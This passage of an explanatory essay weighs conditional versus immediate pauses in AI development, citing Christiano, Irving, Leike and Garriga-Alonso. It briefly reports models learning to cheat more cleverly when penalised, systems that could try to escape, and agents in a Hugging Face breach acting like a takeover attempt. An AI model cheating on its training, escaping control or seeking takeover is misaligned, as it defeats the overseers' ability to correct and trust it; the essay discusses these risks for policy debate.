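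Developers may also remove a warning sign when they try to fix the fault behind it. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member speaking in a personal capacity, says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that people should probably slow down now, until they have the security and institutions to slow down sharply later. On his view, a conditional pause would work only if some slowing down came first.

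Timing is a separate problem, because by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the system already exists, and hackers could steal it or it could try to escape. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects a much worse delay in learning the truth. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim this figure is precise, but uses it to express how many basic disagreements about AI remain open. He wants to pause now because he expects these disagreements to stay open until it is too late to change course.

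Tom Reed reports in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* that Irving thinks the companies' plans for alignment might work, but that all the evidence for them comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways. Irving expects a significant change when systems pass that point. If he is right, today's models could behave well in every test, and that would still be little evidence of how their successors will behave.

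Some researchers expect small failures to give warning before large ones, in which case a conditional pause would work well. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks they can fail many times and learn from it, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The Hugging Face breach fits their view because it was serious enough to alarm people and the company stopped it. Christiano sees the breach as a reason for urgency, because the agents did much of what he would expect in an attempt to take over.

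Irving's argument supports an immediate pause for someone who, like him, thinks the danger is considerable. It doesn't remove the need to estimate the danger, because an early pause still has a downside if the systems are safe. A government could try to avoid the choice by reversing the rule, so that a company must pause unless it can show that its system is safe. The doubts of Astra's testers would then have been enough to stop its release. But if no available test could satisfy the government, the rule would amount to an unconditional pause. A rule that lets companies continue until a clear warning appears similarly amounts to deploying at once if no clear warning can appear in time.
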